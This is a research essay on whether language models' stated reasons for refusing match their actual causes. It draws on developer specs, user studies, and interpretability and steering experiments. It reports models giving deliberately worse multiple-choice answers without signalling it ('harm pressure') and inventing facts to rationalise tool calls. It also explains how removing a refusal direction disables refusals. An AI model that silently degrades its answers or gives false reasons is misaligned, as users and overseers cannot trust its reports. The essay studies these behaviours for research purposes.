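Developers publish rules for how their models should refuse, and those rules don't always require a reason. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution*, which it released in January 2026 and uses to create training data and rank responses, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should be open about not helping, but may withhold its reasons if it judges that prudent. They compare this to being a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude also mustn't give a worse answer while implying that it has done its best.

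A business that builds a product on Claude can tell it to decline certain questions and keep the instruction private. If the office worker were using a furniture shop's assistant, Claude might refuse because the shop had told it to discuss only the shop's products. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude could keep that instruction private, but it couldn't claim that it refused because it was worried about theft.

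The rules are much stricter about false reasons than about missing ones. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude never to lie about itself or its reasoning, and want its visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. Confabulation is harder to fit under these rules, because a model that confabulates isn't lying. The closest rule is probably the one on calibration, under which Claude shouldn't convey more confidence than it has. If Claude couldn't tell why it refused, it would have to say so to follow that rule.

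In other passages relevant to the cabinet case, Askell and Carlsmith say they don't want Claude to refuse reasonable requests by citing unlikely harms, assume bad intent unnecessarily, judge a request by its superficial features, or moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with that guidance, because the codebook counts a brief mention of illegality as an ethical reason and the prompts were harmful.

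OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to follow users' and developers' instructions except in categories that call for refusal or extra caution. In September 2025 it changed the prescribed refusal style to "safe completion", the approach behind the GPT-5 training method that Yuan and colleagues describe. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the change should make responses around safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes on these changes don't specify how much of its reason a model should disclose, or how anyone would check that the reason is true.

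Both companies present these documents as descriptions of intended behaviour, and models don't always follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) reports an audit of 16 models against developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on the version of Claude's constitution then in force, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgemental refusals. In these comparisons each model judged its own responses, so it could have missed its own faults. The models are now old, and an overall score doesn't show how often a stated reason was true.

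### Why the wording is weak evidence about the cause

If training shapes how a model explains its refusals, two models' refusals could have the same cause but different explanations. Harm may therefore have played as large a part in GPT-4o's refusals as in Claude's, even though GPT-4o refuses without giving a reason and Claude gives ethical ones.

The style of refusals can change a lot. Li and colleagues found apologies in over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026. This drop doesn't show that the models used to feel sorry and then stopped. Likewise, a rise in ethical reasons doesn't necessarily mean that the models' motives have changed.

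The problem can be put in terms of probability. Let $R$ mean that a refusal mentions harm, $C$ that the model's representation of harm caused the refusal, and $W$ that words such as "open" and "lock" caused it instead. By Bayes' rule, reading the refusal changes the odds between the two causes as follows:

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(W \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid W)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(W)}$$

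If a model mentions harm in 92% of its refusals regardless of what caused them, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading the stated reason doesn't change the odds. If it mentioned harm in 92% of refusals caused by harm but only 46% of those caused by wording, reading the reason would double the odds in favour of harm. To estimate these two rates, an experimenter needs refusals whose cause is already known from other evidence, because counting stated reasons in a large sample of text doesn't reveal what caused each refusal.

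Li and colleagues found a substantive lead-in before the refusing phrase in only 3% of refusals, on average. So when models give a reason, they mostly write "I can't help" first. For a model that answers directly, the reason is therefore an explanation given after the refusal, even though both are in the same reply.

Recent models write different refusals for different requests. Sympathy was most common in refusals about suicide and self-harm, although about 40% of those refusals also condemned the request. But a reason that fits the topic doesn't show that the same consideration produced the refusal, because the model can read the request again while it writes its reason.

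A stated reason can also be true but leave out an earlier cause. Only 6% of refusals mentioned policy, yet developers write policies and train models to follow them. A model trained the way Yuan and colleagues describe might refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful, and that representation might result from a policy that is no longer in its prompt. "This is harmful" and "my developer trained me to refuse this" would then both be correct. Li and colleagues treat choosing between these explanations as choosing where to place responsibility, and ethical reasons place it on the user's request.

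### What users make of an explanation

Users react better to some refusals that come with a reason. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 adults in the United States each read answers to 18 general questions on topics such as health and law. The answers, some correct and some deliberately false, seemed to appear live, but the researchers had prepared them in advance using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

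Of the five groups of participants, one saw no refusals, two saw two refusals, and two saw four. In each pair, one group read only that the system was unable to answer the question. The other also read a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. All the refusals were knowledge refusals.

When refusals were rare, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which wasn't statistically significant. Every group that saw refusals, with or without a reason, preferred the false answers to them, although participants rated those answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

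After the session, participants also answered questions about AI refusals in general, such as whether they saw a refusal as a sign of failure. Those who had read explanations took a less negative view, whether refusals were rare or frequent, though Nahar and colleagues label that result exploratory. The explanations didn't improve participants' overall rating of the system or make its refusals seem more confident.

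These results measure how well people accept a refusal, and an unfaithful explanation could have the same effect as a faithful one. The study comes close to showing this, because the researchers assigned the reasons themselves and no system had searched for information and failed to find it. Each question had a verified correct answer, which other participants saw. The researchers rotated the two reasons across the questions, and which reason a refusal gave made no difference to the results. Nahar and colleagues warn against treating the reasons as reports of a model's internal state. The study didn't include a comparison with reasons known to be true, so it can't show whether people would have liked those any better.

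Users may react differently to safety refusals. Being told that a system lacks information is unlikely to offend anyone, but an ethical reason can imply that the user has bad intentions. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work by Pasch, who found that users rated ethics-based refusals much lower than ordinary answers.

These reactions can feed back into training. Nahar and colleagues point out that a model trained on people's preferences may learn to guess when it should admit that it doesn't know. Rewarding explanations that people prefer carries a similar risk, since raters who see only the text can't tell which reasons are false.

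A better test of an explanation's usefulness would measure how well it helps users predict the model's decisions. After reading that the model couldn't confirm a right to open the cabinet, the office worker would expect a letter from the landlord to help. An experimenter could ask many users to make such predictions, with and without the explanation, and then submit the requests to the model. If the explanation made their predictions less accurate, it would have misled them, even if they were satisfied with it.

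## What measurements inside models show about how a refusal forms

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that one direction in a model's activations strongly influences whether the model refuses. They computed it with the usual steering method, as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) build on that result in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They summarise it as showing that adding the direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it can make the model refuse harmful ones less often.

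This is good evidence that refusals have an internal cause that an experimenter can find. It doesn't show what the direction represents, because the harmful requests in such an experiment are usually also the ones the model refuses, so the two averages differ in both harmfulness and refusal. If the direction represents harm, changing it in the cabinet case would test the model's explanation that it refused because of the risk of theft. If it represents only the act of refusing, adding enough of it would produce a refusal for any request, and the experiment would not test that explanation.

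### Treating a request as harmful, and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the model's mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. They collected harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, along with harmful requests that it wrongly answered and harmless ones that it wrongly refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few tokens to mark where the user's turn ends.

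Zhao and colleagues found that at the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model later answered lay closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it later refused lay closer to other harmless ones. By the end of the prompt, the requests grouped instead by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. So a model can refuse a request that it internally treats as harmless. If the cabinet refusal was one of these cases, the model's sensible-sounding explanation about theft would be a poor account of the cause.

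Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction for harmfulness from the earlier position. They compared it with the refusal direction using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama 2, the cosine was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals couldn't show that the two directions do different things.

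They therefore designed a test they call reply inversion. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. When the request was for help making a cake, the model answered "No" without steering and "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction. When they added the refusal direction instead, the answer generally stayed "No". They concluded that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction mostly produces a refusal without changing that judgement.

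A reader objected that "refusal" in this test means answering "No", whereas a model that really refused would decline to answer at all, so the direction may not control refusal. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its effect, which is to make words that express refusal more likely, and that the specific words depend on the context. They accepted that this may be shallower than what the reader meant by a true refusal, and they left open whether models represent declining to answer as a separate concept.

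The objection also weakens half of the test, which can't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged. "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a refusal-like word, so a direction that simply promotes such words would produce it whatever the model had judged. In a slide on the opposite case, a request for a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". This looks much more like a push toward a word than a new judgement that the bomb is harmless. The objection doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction, because adding that direction produced "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal word.

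Other evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately doesn't depend on this test. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 to detect harmful prompts that had persuaded the model to answer. It caught 75% of them, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to flag unsafe text. In most of these cases, then, Qwen2 answered even though its activations indicated harm. *HARC* (2026) reports separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) locates harm detection in the middle layers, where the activations carry the least information about which language the user wrote in. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was largest in the late layers and was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

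The ethical reasons models give cover more than harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested whether refusal draws on everything a model represents about right and wrong. The main experiment used 42 matched pairs of requests to OLMo-3, and copied larger and larger portions of the model's moral representations from one request into the other. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing with the portion copied, but the effect on its refusals stopped growing once the portion included a single direction representing harm. About three-quarters of what drove the refusals lay outside the moral representations.

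So if OLMo-3 refuses to help with a cruel but harmless prank and says the prank would be unkind, its unkindness may have had little to do with the refusal. In a smaller check on other models, however, Llama's refusals did seem to draw on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. Li and colleagues' codebook counts "harmful" and "wrong" as the same ethical reason, but these measurements suggest that the difference matters for some models.

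### Lacking the knowledge, or judging it unsafe

All of these experiments concern safety refusals. A knowledge refusal ought to come with a different reason, and one could hope to find a different process behind it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four matched prompts to compare the two. Their instructions for writing the prompts include this example:

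| | Prompt to refuse | Matched prompt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Finding the phone number of a character in a novel | Finding the phone number of the Library of Congress |
| Safety | Finding the phone number of a named person in the user's building | Finding the phone number of the building's management office |

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each as released and after extra training on both kinds of refusal, for six models in total. They started with 600 pairs of prompts and kept only the sets where all six models refused and answered as intended. This makes the comparisons clean, but it probably excluded borderline requests like the one about the cabinet.

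For every set, the researchers took the activation at the final token of each refused prompt and subtracted the activation for the matched prompt that the models answer. Averaging these differences gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals at each layer. The two directions were most similar between a quarter and half of the way through the network, where their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. Unrelated directions in spaces this large have cosines close to 0, so the two overlap a lot. Two newer models gave similar results.

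| Model | Cosine between the two directions | Safety probe's accuracy on knowledge prompts | Knowledge probe's accuracy on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 85% | 59% |
| with refusal training | 0.75 | 85% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 81% | 58% |
| with refusal training | 0.75 | 85% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 86% | 59% |
| with refusal training | 0.70 | 86% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.78 | 84% | 58% |
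| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 84% | 61% |

The overlap could come from the prompts' shared wording. The subtraction guards against this by cancelling whatever a refused prompt has in common with its match. Son and colleagues argue that shared wording can't be the cause, because the two prompts that the models answer resemble each other inside the model even more than the two that they refuse. This argument is a weaker safeguard than the subtraction, since shared wording would also produce that pattern.

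It doesn't cancel a difference that both pairs share. In the example above, both refused prompts ask about an individual, and both answered ones ask about an institution. If many of the 213 sets are like this, part of the shared direction could represent "asks about a person". It can't represent only that, because adding either direction made the models refuse more prompts they would normally answer. The effect was strong in the retrained Llama but small in the retrained Gemma.

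The researchers also split each direction into a shared part and a part specific to one kind of refusal. They scaled both directions to length 1, drew the line halfway between them, and measured how far each reached along it. This gave 0.92 to 0.95, with 0.32 to 0.39 left over at right angles, which they describe as a dominant shared part with a smaller specific one. But for any two directions of length 1 with cosine $c$, these lengths are

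$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} \qquad \text{specific} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

If the cosine $c$ is 0.75, the shared part is 0.94 and the specific part is 0.35. Putting the reported cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 into the formulas gives exactly the reported ranges, so the split contains the same information as the cosine and isn't further evidence of a common mechanism. The numbers can also mislead, because two directions at right angles, with nothing in common, would still have a "shared" part of 0.71.

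A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their matched prompts also worked well on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals did little better than guessing on safety ones. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the part that both kinds of refusal share, and that knowledge refusals depend more on a separate check of whether the model can answer.

A more mundane explanation is that many of the knowledge prompts contain a giveaway, such as a name that doesn't exist. A probe can score about 95% on them by detecting the name, but it will then fail on safety prompts, which have no such name. In four of the six models, the safety probe did slightly better on the knowledge prompts than on safety prompts it hadn't seen, so the knowledge pairs may be easier to tell apart. A fairer test would use real but obscure people in the knowledge prompts to weaken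 the giveaway.

### Does the reason come after the decision?

In Son and colleagues' overall account, which they call "commit-then-specify", a shared process first commits the model to refusing, and later layers specify whether the reason is missing knowledge or a broken rule. If this account were complete, the reason a model gives would seem to be added after the decision, even when it appears in the refusal itself.

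For their main evidence, they took the part of the final layer's knowledge direction that safety refusals don't share and measured how far each kind of refusal lay along it at every layer. Both kinds stayed near zero through most of the network, then separated sharply in the last few layers, with knowledge refusals moving to the positive side and safety refusals to the negative.

Some of this pattern follows from how the measure is built. Two directions of length 1 lie equally far from the line halfway between them, on opposite sides, so the two kinds of refusal had to end up on opposite sides at the final layer. The measure also depends on the size of the activations, which can grow a great deal through a network. In the multilingual model, the change that accompanied a refusal had a size of 2.2 at layer 4 and 81.7 at layer 18. If activations grow similarly in these models, a difference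 that stays in proportion to their size would look like almost nothing in the early layers and a sudden split at the end.

The researchers repeated the measurement with directions from other layers and still found most of the divergence in the late layers. The result therefore doesn't depend on using the final layer's direction, but it could still arise because activations grow larger in later layers. Dividing each measurement by the size of the activations at that layer would show how much of the divergence remains. Two of their other findings also fit poorly with the idea that the grounds for a refusal appear only at the end. The two probes already differed in accuracy in the early layers. At every layer, including the last, a probe for telling the two kinds of refusal apart did much worse than a probe for telling refusals from answers.

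The order of tokens matters as well as the order of layers. Son and colleagues measured only the final token of the prompt, while Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal a few tokens earlier, at the end of the instruction. A model could detect that a request is harmful at that earlier token and pass the result on, with the signal appearing in the late layers of the final token only when it is used to generate the response. Joad and colleagues, who also measured a single position just before the response, say that measurements there could miss signals driven by the input.

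There is a simpler reason to doubt that the model decides to refuse before it has grounds. It refuses to look up a character in a novel but answers the matched question about the Library of Congress. Since the prompts are otherwise alike, the model must have detected the difference between them before committing to the refusal. Whatever it detected is the ground of the refusal, at least in the causal sense, even if the model hasn't yet formed the phrase "I have no record of that person".

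The wording of a refusal seems to form late. At the final layer, Son and colleagues checked which words each direction makes more likely. The shared direction made "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The difference between knowledge refusals and safety refusals separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". They also steered a model on one matched pair of prompts. Adding the part specific to knowledge refusals produced more discussion of uncertainty, and adding the part specific to safety refusals produced more discussion of safety. So an experimenter may be able to change the reason a model gives for refusing by using a different signal from the one that made it refuse, although one pair of prompts is weak evidence.

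An experiment could settle more directly whether the reason for a refusal forms before or after the decision to refuse. Researchers would first erase the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction and check whether the model still refuses. Then they would leave that signal intact and erase only the late difference between the two kinds of refusal. If the first change turns refusals into answers and the second changes only the wording, the reason came before the decision and its expression came after. If erasing the early signal makes no difference, commit-then-specify would look much stronger. A reasoning model could also make the decision while it writes, and testing that needs separate experiments.

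### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that only look dangerous. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals tended to resemble each other more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

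These cosines are lower than Son and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.79, and the prompts could account for much of the gap. Joad and colleagues compared most of their sets with a common pool of harmless prompts, so a difference in topic between hate speech and tax advice would make the directions less alike. Son and colleagues matched topic and phrasing within each set of four, which removes that difference but may itself make the directions more alike. Neither study's cosines measure how similar two refusals are apart from the effect of the prompts.

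Steering along nearly any of the 11 directions had the same effect on refusal rates, which rose together for harmful and harmless requests, often to 100%. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because two directions can't differ in their effect on refusal rates once a model refuses everything. In Qwen, however, steering with the direction for incomplete questions left both refusal rates at about 50%, where they had started. When the researchers removed the main safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models kept refusing roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible and humanising requests, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

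The directions did change what the refusals said. When steered with the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, the model stressed that it isn't human. The direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and the directions from safety prompts produced refusals that mentioned harm or illegality. In these cases, the stated reason reflects a signal present in the model, but the signal came from the experimenter rather than the user's request. An explanation can therefore accurately reflect part of the model's internal state and still be wrong about the request.

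The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to see what the directions have in common. A small set of features was active across the kinds of refusal, while many others, such as features for legal disclaimers, were active in only one or a few. Another language model helped label the features, and some got a harm-related label in one dataset and a capability-related label in another, so the labels are weak evidence of what a particular refusal was about. The split between shared and specific features is better supported, and it is consistent with the steering results.

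### Circuits for harm, and declining by default

Directions summarise many features at once. Lindsey and colleagues instead traced individual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and mapped which ones raised or lowered the activity of others before the first word of a response. One of their prompts asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude refuses because mixing the two gives off a toxic gas, though it will advertise either product alone. The prompt doesn't state the harm, so a filter for alarming words would not flag it.

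Researchers who looked across many harmful prompts found features for specific dangers, most of which also respond to ordinary text such as an article about hacking. These feed into more general features for harmful requests, which respond mainly in conversations with a user and promote refusal. The researchers suggest that a model learns about kinds of harm while it learns to predict text, and that later training connects this knowledge to refusal.

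Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in OLMo-3 with a different method. The model's moral representations were in place by the end of pretraining, but its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the closest equivalent from before post-training, about twice what a matched random comparison gives. However, Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without refusal training already refused a substantial share of requests, so post-training may also strengthen an existing tendency to refuse.

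Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's features for being unable to answer were active by default in conversations with a user. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure by that name. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed these default features, and Claude answered "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, Claude named a sport more or less at random.

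As far as the circuit shows, Claude refused because nothing about the name was familiar enough to cancel the default. It hadn't looked for any record, so "I don't recognise this name" would have been a more faithful explanation. The word "record" can lead a user to conclude that a search came up empty. A familiar name can also lead to a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write, because his name had partly activated the known-answer features even though the model didn't have the answer. The researchers add that their interventions had to be quite strong and that some didn't work, so the circuit is only part of the explanation.

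Some models seem to answer by default instead. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and got 147 refusals, all to questions about things from after the model's training data ended. It usually gave confident wrong answers to obscure older questions. Kazei found a signal for refusing inside the model but none for making up an answer, which suggests that the model tries to answer unless something in the question, such as a recent year, sets off a refusal. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the recent questions it couldn't answer, which looks more like Claude. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training. Two models could therefore both say "I don't have information about that", one because it didn't recognise a name and the other because it noticed a date.

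Kazei also provides the best evidence on whether a refusal direction controls only refusal words. Steering the model strongly toward refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly made nearly all its responses begin with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended up as refusals. The rest went on to answer. Writing the opening words for the model, without changing its activations, produced about the same proportion of refusals. Steering away from refusal mostly turned refusals into wrong answers, so the refusals weren't suppressing facts the model had learned. In this small model, the direction controls how the response begins, but much of what follows depends on which facts the model has learned.

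### When harm changes an ordinary answer

Signals related to harm can also affect a response that isn't a refusal. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of them right. When they put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, though the model still picked an option as usual. They call this effect harm pressure and present the work as preliminary.

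In an invented example, a user writes, "I'm going to steal the files from my manager's cabinet. Which is easier to force, A, a cheap lock, or B, a reinforced one?" The model gives the wrong answer, "B". In a way, it has declined to help, but nothing in the reply shows that.

Goel and colleagues checked whether the sentence about harm changed which option the model marked as correct. The feature that normally marks the correct option was weaker than before, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The problem arose when the model selected an answer. Certain units of the model's attention, called heads, normally pick out the option marked as correct. Under harm pressure, a feature that usually appears when the model refuses and offers an alternative interacted with features for harmful content. This lowered the heads' attention to the correct option,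 often by enough that the model chose the wrong one.

Weakening that one feature, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", brought accuracy back to 93%. Making the wrong option look more harmful to the model brought it back to 81%, which supports the idea that the two options compete and the one that looks more harmful tends to lose. Weakening the harm signal on the correct option didn't reliably help, so the researchers think the model may assess harm in several places.

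There is some evidence that the model knew the answer, but the claim that it lied is harder to defend. A model trying to mislead should have been wrong nearly every time, and with two options, the 48.1% result is about what guessing would give. The mechanism looks more like interference with choosing the right answer than a plan to give the wrong one. Before post-training, the model showed no such effect and got every question right, so the effect may be a by-product of learning to refuse.

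Whatever causes this behavior, the user gets a worse answer with no sign that anything was withheld, and Anthropic's rules tell Claude not to do that. The behavior is also a good test of the model's explanations, because the researchers know what changed the answer. They could ask the model why it chose "B" and count how often it mentions the user's stated intention and how often it instead argues that reinforced locks are easier to force.

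## Experiments on the reasoning a model writes before it answers

A reasoning model may write several hundred words about the office cabinet before it replies. The text might cover who owns the files and a rule about break-ins, and end with the conclusion that the model should refuse. This reasoning may have helped produce the refusal even if it omits a cue that influenced the decision. It may also name the right cue without having had any effect on the refusal.

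### Does the reasoning affect the refusal?

Models pick tokens partly at random, so one request can lead to many different reasoning texts. Yamaguchi and colleagues used this variation to test whether the reasoning text affects the answer. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. Four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, each wrote five reasoning texts per prompt and then five answers per text, for up to 25 answers per prompt from each model. One of the four, GPT-OSS-20B, also scored every answer, including its own, from 0 (complete refusal) to 1 (full compliance) without seeing the reasoning.

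For any one prompt, only chance decides which text the model writes. If the answers that follow one text keep differing from the answers that follow another, the text must be responsible. The researchers measured this by comparing two standard deviations:

$$\sigma_{\text{prompt}} = \sigma(\text{all 25 scores}) \qquad \sigma_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\sigma(\text{the 5 scores after text } j)$$

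Here is how the comparison would work for the cabinet request, with only two texts and four answers to each:

| Case | Scores after text A | Scores after text B | $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ | $\sigma_{\text{text}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text settles the outcome | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The text makes no difference | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model always refuses | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

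The last case is ambiguous because the model may have decided to refuse before it wrote anything, or it may have reached the same conclusion by reasoning both times.

For this comparison, Yamaguchi and colleagues added 500 borderline prompts, because some models, GPT-OSS-20B in particular, refused so much of the main set. In all four models, scores varied less among answers that shared a text:

| Model | Average $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ | Average $\sigma_{\text{text}}$ |
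|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages overstate the effect somewhat, because a group of five scores tends to vary less than a group of 25 even when the text has no effect on the answers. Suppose a model refuses 24 times and helps once, so that $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.196. Four of the five texts show no variation and the fifth has a standard deviation of 0.4, so $\sigma_{\text{text}}$ is 0.08. The figure has fallen by more than half, though a single stray answer is no evidence about the reasoning. Shuffling the answers among the texts and recomputing would show how much of each drop comes from the smaller groups. Group size can't explain the whole drop for GPT-OSS-20B, whose figure fell to a fifteenth of its starting value, because chance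 alone wouldn't on average cut it below about 40%.

The better evidence comes from prompts where a model was split between refusing and helping overall, but almost always made the same choice after the same written reasoning. If each answer were an independent coin toss, five groups of five answers would all be unanimous for about one prompt in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 such prompts for each of the two models they examined further. For those prompts, the written reasoning clearly helped determine whether the model refused.

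### Where in the text the outcome settles

The researchers then looked for the part of the reasoning that determined the outcome. They kept the first sentence of a text and had the model write the rest ten times, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. Once all ten continuations reach the same outcome, the sentences kept so far have largely determined it.

This often happened after one sentence in the distilled Llama model, a smaller model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. For one request, the researchers took five opening sentences that described it in very similar words and sampled 15 continuations from each. Average compliance ranged from 0 to 0.98 across the five sentences. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so both models may have learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1.

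These results show that the reasoning text affects the model's decision, but they are poor evidence that the reasons in it do. An opening sentence that only restates a request gives no reason to refuse it. If the model then writes a careful paragraph about theft, the outcome is already largely fixed. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may produce "the form of deliberation without its full function", because the smaller model copies finished reasoning instead of learning which reasoning works.

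In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually as the text went on. OpenAI trained this model with deliberative alignment, a method that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described in December 2024. The method has the same two stages as OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5. The first teaches a model to recall written safety rules and reason about how they apply to a request, and the second rewards it according to a judge model that takes safety into account. Given the cabinet request, a model trained this way might recall a rule against helping with crimes and reason about whether opening one's own office furniture falls under it before choosing an answer.

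If deliberative alignment works as intended, the model uses the rule to reach its decision, and citing the rule is a faithful explanation. But the first stage also teaches the model to write about rules, so it could cite one out of habit. The gradual pattern favours the first possibility but doesn't establish it, because the experiment didn't test which sentences in the text affected the decision. Replacing the recalled rule with a more permissive one partway through the reasoning would test this. If the model still refuses and cites the original rule, the citation probably had little effect on the decision.

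In an example from the same study, removing a refusal direction from GPT-OSS-20B's activations changed both its stated reasons and its answer. Before the removal, the model wrote that its policy forbade the request and then refused. Afterward, it wrote about innocent reasons the user might have and then complied.

The comparison between the two models is limited because they differ in size as well as training, and because the researchers chose these prompts for the effect that the written reasoning had on what the model did. GPT-OSS-20B's low $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ means that on most prompts it did the same thing whatever it wrote, so resampling can't show when it made those decisions.

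### Decisions that a probe can read in advance

Researchers can use probes to look for a decision before the model writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model calls a tool, such as a search function, or replies without one. Some of these choices amount to refusals. For example, if the user asks for a song and the only available tool sets the volume, the model should reply that it can't play music.

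They trained linear probes on the activations of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first token of reasoning, using two benchmarks. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case where the model called a tool above a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored over 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and over 0.95 in three.

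To test whether this early signal influenced the decision, the researchers steered the models toward or away from calling a tool. They report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the flips at the strongest setting, and each figure is based on 100 cases. Only Qwen3-4B could also run with its reasoning switched off.

| Model and benchmark | Direction of steering | Flipped, reasoning on | Flipped, reasoning off |
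|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | away from the tool | 49% | 18% |
| | toward the tool | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | away from the tool | 26% | 20% |
| | toward the tool | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | away from the tool | 11% | – |
| | toward the tool | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | away from the tool | 58% | – |
| | toward the tool | 79% | – |

As a control, the researchers added a direction from an unrelated true/false task. It flipped nothing, so the flips in the main experiment weren't just the result of disturbing the model.

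The reasoning usually supported the decision the model was steered toward. In the song example, Qwen3-4B without steering wrote that it had no way to play audio, and declined. When steered toward using a tool, it wrote the same thing but added that the user must want the volume set, and then set it to 100.

Two other language models, acting as judges, sorted the changed reasoning into categories. Across both tested models and both benchmarks, the judges agreed on the category for 161 flips toward calling a tool. In 108 of these, the tested model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In another 48, it had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. The judges also agreed on the category for 88 flips away from calling a tool, and only four of those involved invention.

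That difference doesn't mean models rationalise less when they decline. A model that calls a tool without the necessary information has to make something up, but a model that declines only has to find a concern. One user asked for a unisex hair salon in a named city, and the unsteered model looked one up straight away. The steered model reasoned at length about the user not having named the state, then replied that the request was incomplete. That explanation is accurate and a user would probably accept it, but the model declined because the experimenters had added a vector to its activations. The same could happen if a model refused the cabinet request for some hidden reason and then noticed that the user hadn't proved ownership.

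### Why an early leaning doesn't make the text idle

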